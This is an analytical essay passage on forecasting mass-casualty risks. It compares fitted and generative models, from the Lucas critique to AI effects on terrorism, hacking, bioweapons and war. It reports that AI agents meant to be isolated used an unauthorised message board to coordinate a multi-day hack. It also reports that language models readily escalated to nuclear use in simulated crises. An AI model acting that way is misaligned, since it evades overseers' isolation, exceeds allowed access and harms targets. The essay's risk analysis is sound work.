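Blanchard's result was mixed. He re-estimated two equations from large models in official use, adding one year of data at a time. The Phillips curve barely moved, at least until 1982. The equation linking long-term to short-term interest rates did move, and Blanchard accepted that Lucas's critique applied to it. One would probably expect the critique to apply there first, because bond traders can make money by anticipating the central bank, while a firm setting the price of shoes has less reason to follow the bank's announcements.

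Economists disputed what these tests showed. Bennett McCallum objected that people may not have believed the Federal Reserve would stick to its policy, in which case they had no reason to change their behaviour yet. John Taylor found a shift in the Phillips curve where Blanchard had found none, though he distrusted his own estimate because the sample was small.

Keynesian models failed to predict that high inflation and high unemployment would occur together in the 1970s. Lawrence Klein, who built several of these models, blamed causes missing from them instead of changes in people's behaviour. The models had no proper account of energy or food, and Klein recalled that many people had overlooked oil because it made up only a tiny share of national output. Otto Eckstein used a large model to test seven shocks separately, including changes in monetary and fiscal policy. Only the rise in oil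 prices reproduced both the inflation and the unemployment.

If Klein and Eckstein were right, a model can pass the tests that the Lucas critique suggests and still fail badly. On their account, oil had what Haavelmo called a large potential influence but a small factual one, meaning that it could affect the economy a lot but had so far changed too little to do so. Checking whether households had changed their spending habits would not have revealed the problem, because changes in behavior did not cause the failure. The same problem matters for forecasting catastrophes, where critics often worry about a cause that hardly appears in the record.

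### Are models built on individual choices immune?

Many central banks now use *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) models, which derive the course of the economy from the plans of forward-looking households and firms. A report on the Bank of Israel's model calls its policy analysis immune to the Lucas critique, and one on the Swiss National Bank's model makes a slightly more cautious claim. Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* traces this confidence to a reading of Lucas that became popular in the 1980s, according to which a model's parameters are stable because the model starts from individual choices.

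Sergi argues that economists never settled whether DSGE models are vulnerable to the Lucas critique. Some who work with the models have published evidence or arguments that they are. Lucas disagreed with some of his followers, writing in 1981 that a claim of invariance "must be defended on empirical, not logical grounds". Starting from individual choices gives a reason to hope that a parameter will stay the same, but a modeller may describe those choices wrongly. The same applies to models of terrorism that start from the choices of planners and police.

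### When old data can predict a new rule

Economists have since found conditions under which fitted responses predict the effect of a new policy rule. Central banks sometimes depart from their usual rule, and economists can measure what happens after these surprises. Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed simulating a new rule by adding a fresh surprise in every period, each just large enough to make the interest rate follow that rule. Lucas's objection applies to this method because the people in the simulation keep being surprised by a policy that real people would have learned to expect.

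McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, remove the repeated surprises. They combine several kinds of surprise that all arrive at the start, including news about interest rates in later periods. Suppose that a one-point rise for this year only lowers this year's inflation by 0.3 points, and that news of a one-point rise next year lowers this year's inflation by 0.2 points (the numbers are invented). After an oil shock, a new rule would make the rate one point higher this year and half a point higher next year. If everyone understands the rule, this year's inflation falls by

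0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 points

while the method of repeated surprises gives only 0.3. The calculation takes account of expectations without any model of how firms set prices. In practice the economist also has to find the interest-rate path that is consistent with the new rule once inflation has reacted to it.

McKay and Wolf prove that this works under two conditions. First, policy must affect people only through the current and expected path of the interest rate, and it must not matter whether that path comes from a rule or a surprise. Second, effects must be linear, so that doubling a change doubles its effect. Many standard models meet the first condition, but models in which people try to infer something from policy, such as Lucas's own model of suppliers, do not. Because of the second condition, the method is a poor guide to changes that move the economy's long-run position, such as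 a new inflation target.

The data requirements are also heavy. An economist would need 20 distinct kinds of surprise to reproduce any possible path over 20 quarters. With only two, McKay and Wolf could closely approximate several alternative rules, but not a rule that holds the interest rate fixed.

Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, found that existing studies mostly measure the effects of short-lived changes in interest rates, so evidence on longer-lasting changes has to come from a model. They took the short-lived effects from the data and used structural models only for the longer-lasting ones. The models added little on two historical questions, about the volatility of the post-war economy and about the Great Recession, but mattered a great deal for the inflation that began in 2021. Two kinds of model matched the evidence on short-lived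 changes equally well but disagreed about what promises about future rates could have done. In models with standard expectations, the central bank could have used such promises to lower inflation with little or no short-run loss of output, but the promises did not work in models where firms pay less attention to the distant future.

Beraja (2022) gives an example of this problem in *A Semi-structural Methodology for Policy Counterfactuals*. He compares a standard model with one in which firms borrow to pay for labour and materials, so that a higher interest rate raises their costs. He chooses parameters that make the two models produce identical data under the old policy rule. In both, a demand shock of a given size raises output by 1.70 and inflation by 1.46. Then the central bank stops reacting to output. The same shock now raises output by 5.32 and inflation by 5.86 in the standard model,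 and output by 5.72 and inflation by 5.36 in the other. An economist with data only from the old regime, however much of it, could not have known which prediction to believe.

The difference is under 10 per cent here, and some differences between models don't matter at all. Beraja shows that a model with inattentive firms can have exactly the same equations as the standard one, in which case both predict the same effects for every policy. So a forecaster needs the right equations but doesn't need to know all the psychology behind them. In his example each private-sector equation has twelve unknown coefficients, and the old data supply only six restrictions on them, so the economist has to assume the other six. One natural assumption is that the interest rate has no direct effect on inflation, which is false if firms borrow.

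This problem is worse for the two models of terrorism described earlier, which fit the same curve but disagree completely about policing. McKay and Wolf's method helps little, because large attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how they respond to surprises in policing. Effects on the tail are also far from linear, especially for an outbreak with R close to 1, so nobody can predict the effect of a large change by scaling up the effect of a small one.

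### Modest interventions and changes of regime

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha offered a simpler defence of fitted responses in 2003. If a policy departs only slightly from the usual pattern, the public will take a long time to notice and will meanwhile behave as before. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relies on this argument but accepts that people who pay attention would eventually see that the surprises no longer look random.

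A rough calculation shows how size matters. Suppose that ordinary quarterly surprises in the interest rate average zero with a standard deviation of σ, and that policy now adds δ to each of them. An observer who averages n quarters can see a shift of two standard errors once

n = 4 × (σ/δ)²

This takes 16 quarters if δ is half of σ, but only one if δ is twice σ. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (Wang, 2026) similarly considers simulated surprises most credible when they are moderate and brief. A series of large surprises in the same direction looks like a change of regime, so people may revise their beliefs.

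The defence covers only people's responses to an intervention. An intervention that nobody notices can still change the mechanism directly, and a small change in a mechanism may have a large effect on a tail. In the planning model of terrorism, if police become 10 per cent faster at foiling plots without the planners knowing, β rises from 1.4 to 1.54, and an attack 1,000 times the minimum size becomes 62 per cent less likely. An intervention can therefore be modest in Leeper and Zha's sense and still make the old curve badly wrong.

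### Sequence models in simulated economies

In July 2026, Xu published a benchmark of purely fitted models, *DSGE as a Structured World Model*. Xu (2026) simulated eight economies with 11 to 230 variables each, trained several kinds of model on the resulting data, and then changed the conditions. The models ranged from a linear regression to highly flexible models such as a Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Each model had to predict the economy's next state from its current state and the shocks about to hit it.

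The models did well under ordinary conditions, with errors between 0.004 and 0.08 on a scale where 1 is a variable's normal variation. Xu then tested them with shocks five times the usual size and, separately, with a new policy. The table shows the errors in four of the economies.

| New policy | Extreme shocks: linear | Extreme shocks: Transformer | New policy: linear | New policy: Transformer |
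|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 1.97 | 4.33 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Government spends more, and more persistently | 0.25 | 3.82 | 0.69 | 2.91 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 0.22 | 3.68 | 5.68 | 4.23 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 0.19 | 3.93 | 18.88 | 15.11 |

Xu reports in the paper's summary that the flexible models' errors rose to as much as about 40 times their ordinary level under extreme shocks, but elsewhere puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. When shocks are five times as large, the variables move roughly five times as far, so an error near 4 means the Transformer missed most of the movement. The linear model did much better because it extends a straight line beyond the range of the data, and these economies are roughly linear.

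How well the models held up under a new policy depended on whether it took the economy outside the conditions they were trained on, not on how simple they were. A central bank that reacts more strongly to inflation keeps the economy closer to its normal state, so the economy stayed within those conditions. A lower cost of starting a firm raised the typical number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4. Every model then failed, and the linear one had the largest error. This agrees with the Keynesian tests, which found stable coefficients after policy changes that may not have moved the economy very far.

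Xu next retrained the same models on data that the economies' own equations had generated under many policies and larger shocks, without increasing the amount of data. In the economy with cheaper entry for firms, the Transformer's error under the new policy fell from 15.11 to 0.30. But the new training data covered the range of policies used in the test, so the test no longer showed whether the models could handle an unfamiliar policy. In two economies with slow-changing variables, the broader training made the flexible models worse at handling extreme shocks.

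The structural equations have an unfair advantage in this experiment because the simulated economies follow them by construction. Xu acknowledges that if a real economy differs from the theory, the extra training data could be wrong with no sign of the error. Even a small departure from the correct equations can cause large errors. A simplified version, accurate only near the normal state, had an error of 0.80 under extreme shocks, compared with 0.37 for a small neural network with no economic theory. Xu also tuned the networks only modestly, predicted just one period ahead, and did not check whether broad training data from another source would have worked as well. The benchmark shows how fitted models fail outside their data, but not that a theory of the real economy would do better there.

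### Wars and political crises

Research on conflict seems to have no equally direct comparison of the two kinds of model, but fitted relationships have failed there. In 2011 Lars-Erik Cederman, Camber Warren and Didier Sornette tested the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's claim that the French Revolution had transformed war by drawing whole nations into it. They found that wars tended to be more severe after the Revolution than before it, and linked the change to nationalism and mass mobilisation.

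A forecaster in 1780 who fitted a curve to earlier wars would therefore have underestimated the wars to come. Clauset's finding of stability since 1823 doesn't contradict this, because his data begin after the shift. Together, the results suggest that the tail of war sizes can stay much the same for a long time, but that a political change can move it.

A generative model might not have prevented the forecaster's error. Nothing in Cederman's simulation of states at war represents citizens becoming willing to fight for a nation. A modeller in 1780 could have represented mass conscription as an increase in the share of resources that states can use for war, but only after thinking of it. With that idea, the modeller could have used the simulation, but not the fitted curve, to work out the consequences.

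Forecasts of political instability have lost accuracy more slowly. In 2010 researchers with the Political Instability Task Force, a group funded by the US government, published a model that identified countries at risk of civil war or the collapse of their government. It used only a few factors, including the type of regime, infant mortality and conflict in neighbouring countries, and its accuracy was above 80 per cent. Drew Bowlsby, Erica Chenoweth and two co-authors later found that the model was less accurate for more recent years, and that the factors that best predict instability vary from one period to another.

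This is good evidence against treating the coefficients as permanent, but weak evidence for generative models, since Bowlsby and colleagues did not compare the old model with one built on a mechanism. The forecasts also concern whether a crisis begins, which affects the event rate. The number of deaths in each crisis could have remained stable or changed much more.

### Forecasts of Covid-19

The pandemic gave forecasters a quicker test, since they could compare their predictions with the death toll within weeks. One of the most influential early forecasts in the United States came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Its first model fitted a bell-shaped curve to deaths instead of simulating infection. The curve's shape was based on places where deaths had already peaked, at first mainly Wuhan. In early April 2020 the institute's central forecast was about 60,000 American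 deaths by August, but the country passed that number before the end of April.

The curve assumed that deaths would fall about as quickly as they had risen. In much of the United States they fell slowly, a pattern that the behavioural models described earlier can reproduce. The institute added a transmission model in May.

The results of mechanistic models also depended on assumptions about how people would behave. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London calculated that about 2.2 million Americans would die if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour. The team presented this as a scenario and thought it unlikely that nobody would react. Since people did react, we can't use the eventual death toll to check the calculation. Anyone who took it as a forecast would have underestimated how much Americans would respond. The fitted curve erred the other way because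 it was built on the assumption that they would respond much as people had in Wuhan.

Later comparisons did not clearly favour mechanistic models. A large group of forecasters led by Estee Cramer scored weekly predictions of US COVID-19 deaths from many teams, some using models of transmission and others only statistical patterns. About a third of the models did no better than a naive forecast that carried the latest figure forward. A combination of forecasts from both kinds of model performed most consistently. Most of the predictions looked only a few weeks ahead, which left less time for behaviour or policy to change, so we can learn little from them about which kind would stay accurate after a larger change.

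Hong and colleagues' comparison of forecasts two to three months ahead is more informative on that point. The model that forecast worse in three of the four states was also mechanistic, but it had no term for people's caution.

The same reasoning explains most of the earlier cases. A model that included oil could handle the 1973 shock, whether or not it described households as planning ahead. A forward-looking model could still fail in 1979 if it misrepresented expectations. In each case the forecaster has to identify the change, find the quantity in the model that it would affect, and have some evidence of how large the effect would be. A generative model makes the second step easier, because its parameters stand for separate things. A fitted tail has only an exponent and a rate, so a forecaster who expects police to improve or a disease to spread faster can't tell from the curve alone how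 much to adjust either one.

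## Which parts of these models would AI change?

AI could change almost every quantity in the generative models described so far, but researchers have measured its effect on only a few, and hardly any of those measurements involve deaths. The clearest evidence comes from attacks on computer networks, where AI can now do skilled work quickly and cheaply. The only large trial of AI assistance with the laboratory work behind a biological attack found no significant benefit, but it tested AI models from mid-2025. There is even less evidence on how attackers and governments will respond.

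### Planning against detection

In the planning model of terrorism, β is the rate at which police foil plots divided by the rate at which planning makes a plot deadlier. AI may speed up both, so the chance of a very deadly attack depends on which rate rises by the larger percentage. If β starts at 1.4, and planning becomes 20 per cent faster and detection 10 per cent faster, β falls to 1.28 and an attack 1,000 times the minimum size becomes 2.2 times as likely. If the two percentages are swapped, β rises from 1.4 to 1.53 and the same attack becomes 58 per cent less likely. Nobody has measured either percentage for real plots, but tests of hacking give some idea of how fast an AI attacker can work.

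The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, builds imitation company networks for the models to break into. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete success on one of these networks, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, carried out all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

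A month later, a newer version of the model also completed AISI's second network, which no model had done before, though nobody was defending either network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of hacking task a model can complete four times out of five had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate was eight months, and the two newest models beat both trends.

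AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to a single run. It also says AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

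These results are evidence about the speed of attack, μ in the planning model. They are much weaker evidence about detection, ν, because Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

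An outside test in September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), did measure evasion. It found a sharp improvement in hacking ability overall, but GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and failed against fully hardened targets. If this pattern is general, AI has so far raised μ without making attackers much harder to spot, and the planning model would predict a heavier tail.

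Defenders can use the same models. AISI spent two weeks using them to look for flaws in its own research platform and fixed several, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users. Early access to a new model gives defenders a short head start. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. An organisation that takes years to replace its old systems gains little from such a short lead.

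None of the attacks in these tests would have killed anyone. A real attack on a hospital or power grid might, but the tests don't measure how often hacking kills people or how many it kills. They therefore show that one input to this kind of model is changing, but they don't give a new value of β.

### Can novices do the laboratory work?

An infection can spread far beyond the people an attacker reaches directly, so help with biology could matter more than help with hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run by Active Site, an American non-profit. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and 77 could also use large language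 models, the technology behind chatbots, with the safety filters turned off. None received training in the methods.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

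In the contagion calculation, this kind of improvement adds deliberate introductions without changing R, so epidemics would become more frequent but no larger. The trial did not test whether AI could help someone make a pathogen more contagious, which would be far more serious.

Researchers disagree about why the novices failed. One view is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice was also to blame. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having asked for the right pieces, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) went on to succeed. But many had also asked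 for wrong pieces. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41 per cent.

That figure may overstate how much better advice would help, since the 29 could have been the most able participants. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because AI developers can correct bad advice much faster than a novice can learn to handle cells. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak safeguard anyway, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills.

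AI helps much more with biology done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found in *ABC-Bench* that every AI agent they tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks, though agents did less well when a task needed new reasoning.

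People can have a capable model and still get poor answers from it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on a test of practical virology: 22 per cent for experts, 28 per cent for novices using language models, and 55 to 61 per cent for recent models by themselves. The novices therefore scored about half as high as the models alone. The models have gaps too. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects and asked them what to do next. The best agents met only about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided.

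Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would be the obvious way to settle the matter, but the closest study so far is much smaller. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a study in which 20 people planned how to reconstruct a virus but did no laboratory work. It compared a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, and found no statistically significant difference. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The study can't establish that with 20 people and one extreme result, and comparing two models can't show how much either adds to an internet search.

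AI companies also publish their own assessments in documents called system cards, which they release with new models. Anthropic separates help with known chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1, from help with novel ones, CB-2. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having the CB-1 capability but not CB-2. A month earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons. Anthropic thought its more powerful Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this judgement much less clear than before and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

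The Active Site trial provides no evidence about well-resourced attackers, since all its participants were novices. Anthropic's findings do cover such attackers, but the company was assessing its own products. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the verdict on the later Mythos 5.1, recommends new tests and independent assessments. The most recent automated test for novel weapons that its reviewers knew of was from May 2026, and tests can become outdated as quickly as models do.

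Anthropic's two categories roughly match two of the changes a forecaster has to separate. Help with a known weapon shifts a parameter if people have already killed with that weapon, and a novel weapon would add a new pathway. But if no one has ever caused a large epidemic on purpose with a known pathogen, the first such attack would also add a new pathway.

### Does a large attack still need a large group?

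In the merging model of terrorism, large attacks are rare because large groups are rare. AI could make large groups more common by helping people find each other and cooperate. It could also replace some members, so that smaller groups could carry out large attacks.

Making cooperation easier would not by itself change β, because β doesn't depend on the overall rate at which groups merge. But the tail would get heavier if AI sped up mergers among small groups the most. That is plausible, since small cells may gain more from AI help with organising than large movements that already have organisers.

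Replacing people has a larger effect. In the earlier example, a pool of 10,000 people forms about 6,100 groups. Most have one member, and only about two have 100 or more. Suppose each person can direct 99 AI agents, and each agent does the work of one member. All 6,100 groups then have an effective size of at least 100. β is still 1.5, because every group has grown by the same factor, but very large attacks become 1,000 times as frequent.

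In practice, groups would probably have different numbers of agents, depending on what they could afford. If spending follows a power law with an exponent of 1 and is unrelated to the number of people in the group, β falls from 1.5 to 1, and the 1,000-fold event becomes 32 times as likely. The size of the largest attacks would then depend mainly on spending, and the merging of groups would no longer explain the exponent.

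There is some evidence that agents can coordinate in large numbers without a human group. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack.

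Agents that share a task and a message board may cooperate much more easily than terrorists who fear informers. The agents in this incident also worked entirely on computers. The incident therefore casts doubt on the assumption of a fixed pool of people for hacking, but not yet for attacks that require someone to obtain materials and carry them to a target. The link between group size and deaths was in doubt before AI, since Clauset and Gleditsch found that larger terrorist organisations attack more often but not more severely.

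### Who would try, and who would try to stop them?

The tests described so far hold people's choices fixed, but Lucas's argument is about what happens when those choices change. The number of people who attempt an attack depends on what they expect AI to do for them, whether or not they are right.

The Active Site trial contains some evidence on such expectations. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people with the models became less convinced that they were helping. If would-be attackers also overrate AI, attempts will rise even if AI doesn't improve anyone's chances. In the first section's example, 40 attempts a year with a success rate of one in 20 produced two events a year. If 20 more groups try each year because they overrate AI, and they succeed half as often as the others, the total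 rises to 2.5 events a year.

Governments and companies are also changing their behaviour. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in *Science* listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025, when they could no longer rule out their models helping people with little scientific training make biological weapons.

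These precautions make the test results harder to use in a forecast. Active Site turned off the safety filters and AISI disabled the safeguards to find out what the models could do. Like the Imperial College calculation of Covid-19 deaths with no change in behaviour, their results describe what could happen if nobody responded, and they are published to get people to respond.

A few years without an attack would be hard to interpret for the same reason. AI might give attackers little help, or filters and DNA screening might be working. Concluding that the screening was unnecessary would be the same mistake as concluding that Fort Knox doesn't need guards because it has never been robbed.

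After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Help Net Security reports that he also advised them to fix known weaknesses within hours rather than days. If organisations follow this advice, future attacks will succeed less often than one would forecast from today's networks. If they don't, attackers may reasonably expect easier targets and try more often.

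### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Governments might also use AI to help decide whether to escalate a conflict, which could affect the war curve more than any new weapon. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play out nuclear crises over more than 300 turns in total. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports his main result, that all three models readily crossed the nuclear threshold. It also reports a 2024 finding by Lamparth and colleagues that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

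In Clauset and colleagues' 2025 simulation, the largest wars depend on how much the intensity of fighting varies from year to year. AI advisers that favour escalation could increase this variation and so make the tail heavier. Estimating the size of the effect would be rash, however, because Lamparth and colleagues also found that language models' answers changed considerably when the scenario changed. Payne ran all his simulations in English, and the paper on Japanese examines whether another language can make models more restrained. If the wording or language of a question changes the answer, a modeller has no stable parameter to use. Participants in simulations also face no real consequences.

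Even AI advisers that are no more aggressive than people could change the tail of the distribution if many governments use the same ones. Suppose ten governments face a crisis and each has a 5 per cent chance of escalating. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five escalate is about one in 16,000. If all ten follow the same model and it gives them the same advice, the chance is one in 20. The expected number of escalations is 0.5 in both cases, so an analyst who tracked only the average would see no change.

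Clauset suggests that the war record looks steady because many separate actors make the decisions. Those decisions would also be less separate if the actors took advice from the same few AI models. Railways and machine guns spread to many countries, but each country still decided for itself when to fight, so earlier inventions aren't a good test of what would happen with shared advice.

### Adding a new pathway

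AI might also create a new cause of death, which neither faster planning nor more aggressive advice requires. A possible first step came in August 2026, when scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, published the first viruses designed with generative AI. Ozkan (2026), in *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time*, reports that they made nearly 300 of the designs and 16 worked. All 16 were *bacteriophages*, viruses that infect bacteria and not people.

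*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) disputes how new the viruses were, because the researchers had trained the model further on close relatives of the virus they asked it to design. On this view, it is like a model that has read one poem over a hundred times and, given the opening line, produces a slightly altered version. The experiment shows that AI can help produce a working virus, which is some evidence that a new pathway might exist, but it doesn't estimate how often such a pathway would cause deaths, or how many.

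A forecaster can still write down how a new pathway would enter the calculation. For events that kill at least x people,

new rate(x) = c(x) × old rate(x) + p(x)

Here p(x) is the rate of such events through the new pathway, and c(x) is the factor by which AI multiplies the rate through the old ones. This factor is above 1 if AI makes old kinds of attack more frequent or more deadly, and below 1 if it mainly helps the police, doctors or diplomats. It depends on x because AI may affect small and large events differently.

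To show what a rare pathway can do, we start with the curve for interstate wars, with 0.28 wars a year above 7,061 deaths and β = 0.53, and set c(x) to 1. We then add an invented pathway that causes one event a century with more than 10,000 deaths, with β = 0.3. Its tail is so heavy that half of the events kill at least 100,000 people and 3 per cent kill at least a billion.

| Deaths at least | Wars a year | New-pathway events a year | Increase in the total rate |
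|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.010 | 4 per cent |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 0.0046 | 0.0011 | 24 per cent |
| 1 billion | 0.00052 | 0.00032 | about 60 per cent |

The new pathway accounts for only about 4 per cent of the events above 10,000 deaths, so it would be very hard to detect in the record. There is a 78 per cent chance that it causes no such event in its first 25 years. Yet it raises the rate of events as deadly as the Second World War by nearly a quarter, and the chance of at least one in a century from 37 to 43 per cent.

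A rise of six percentage points is well within the uncertainty of the old forecast, which ranged from 23 to 55 per cent when β varied by its margin of error. For catastrophes of this size, ignoring the new pathway would therefore cause a smaller error than misjudging β slightly. The new pathway matters more for larger catastrophes, of which the record contains no examples.

All the inputs for the new pathway are invented, and the results depend heavily on them. If β were 0.53 for both curves, the new pathway would add 4 per cent at every size. The comparison also mixes two kinds of death toll, since the war data include only battle deaths and a new pathway might kill mainly civilians.

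World population, about 8 billion, limits both curves. Without that limit, the new pathway would overtake the old one only at about 9 billion deaths. Cirillo and Taleb's method of imposing a ceiling barely changes the comparison at 1 billion deaths. But it makes both curves fall to zero at 8 billion, and nobody has data to show how they should fall between 1 billion and 8 billion.

### When is history a lower bound?

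If AI adds new dangers to the old ones, the historical rate might seem to be a safe minimum. The formula shows when that is true. Subtracting the old rate from both sides gives

new rate(x) − old rate(x) = (c(x) − 1) × old rate(x) + p(x)

A rate can't be negative, so p(x) is at least zero. If c(x) is at least 1, neither term on the right is negative, so the new rate is at least as high as the old one. If c(x) is below 1, the first term is negative, and the total rate falls unless the new pathway makes up the loss. A forecaster who knows nothing else about p(x) can therefore treat the historical rate as a lower bound only if c(x) is at least 1.

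In the invented example, the new pathway would offset a reduction in wars of the old kind of up to 4 per cent at 10,000 deaths, 24 per cent at the size of the Second World War and about 60 per cent at a billion deaths. If AI prevented 30 per cent of these wars at every size, events as deadly as the Second World War would become rarer, but events with a billion deaths would become more common.

c(x) can also cross 1 within a single kind of violence. Take terrorist attacks with at least 12 deaths, where β is about 1.4, and suppose that AI doubles the number of such attacks. If planning becomes 10 per cent faster and detection 20 per cent faster, the planning model gives

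c(x) = 2 × (x / 12)^(−0.127)

The new rate would be twice the historical rate at 12 deaths, equal to it at about 2,800 deaths and 0.83 times it at 12,000. The historical rate would therefore be a lower bound for small attacks but too high for very large ones, unless a new pathway to such attacks made up the difference. On these figures there would be fewer very large attacks, although an analyst who watched the number of ordinary attacks double would naturally expect more.

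The evidence does not yet show whether c(x) is above or below 1 for any kind of mass death. The hacking tests suggest that attackers can do more against undefended or lightly watched networks. The Active Site trial is compatible with either a rise or a fall in novices' success. Neither the trial nor the hacking tests include how governments would respond. The only evidence on wars comes from simulations. Treating history as a lower bound is therefore a further assumption about AI, and it needs its own evidence even if it seems cautious.

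### The three kinds of change compared

| Change | Example with AI | Fitted tail | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter shift | Planning speeds up more than detection | β or the event rate changes, but the old curve gives no way to calculate the new value. | The modeller can calculate the new tail after measuring the parameter, if the mechanism is right. |
| Response | More groups attempt attacks, or governments screen DNA orders | The curve reflects how people behaved in the past and fails if they now behave differently. | The model fails too, unless it includes a rule for behaviour that still holds. |
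| New pathway | Someone releases a designed pathogen with no natural counterpart | The curve may still describe the old pathways but leaves out p(x). | The model leaves out p(x) until someone adds the pathway. It can then give the sizes of events, but their frequency needs separate evidence. |

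## How can the historical record still be used in forecasting AI catastrophe?

A forecaster can use the historical rate to estimate the risk from old kinds of catastrophe without treating it as a forecast of the total risk. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks every forecast should begin with a *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question for their frequency to indicate how likely it is. He argues that people usually picture risks through stories, most of which are too specific to be probable and too simple about causes.

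### Old rates and new technologies

Steinhardt collected 85 catastrophes from lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Seventeen killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of these have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. Above that size, deaths as a share of population follow a power law with β close to 1, so he puts events that kill 10 per cent of humanity at 0.2 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 25 years. That estimate depends heavily on the power law, since a rate of 0.2 per cent a year implies only about one such event since 1500.

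The decades since about 1960 have been calm. This is weak evidence that the rate has fallen, because a constant rate of 2 per cent a year would produce a 65-year gap about 27 per cent of the time. Steinhardt finds a better reason to adjust the rate by looking at what caused the events. Famines have probably declined because people produce and store food better, and he hopes this will last. If it does, the future rate might be about half the historical one, since famines make up nearly half of the seventeen events. He is less confident that the decline in wars will last.

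Steinhardt argues that historical rates of catastrophe help show what is actually new, though many people object that modern technology makes those rates meaningless. The existence of a technology can't by itself change the estimate much, because people have invented many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. He looks instead for properties that a technology shares with past causes of mass death. These causes either began on a global scale, as large natural events do, or reached it by replicating or coordinating.

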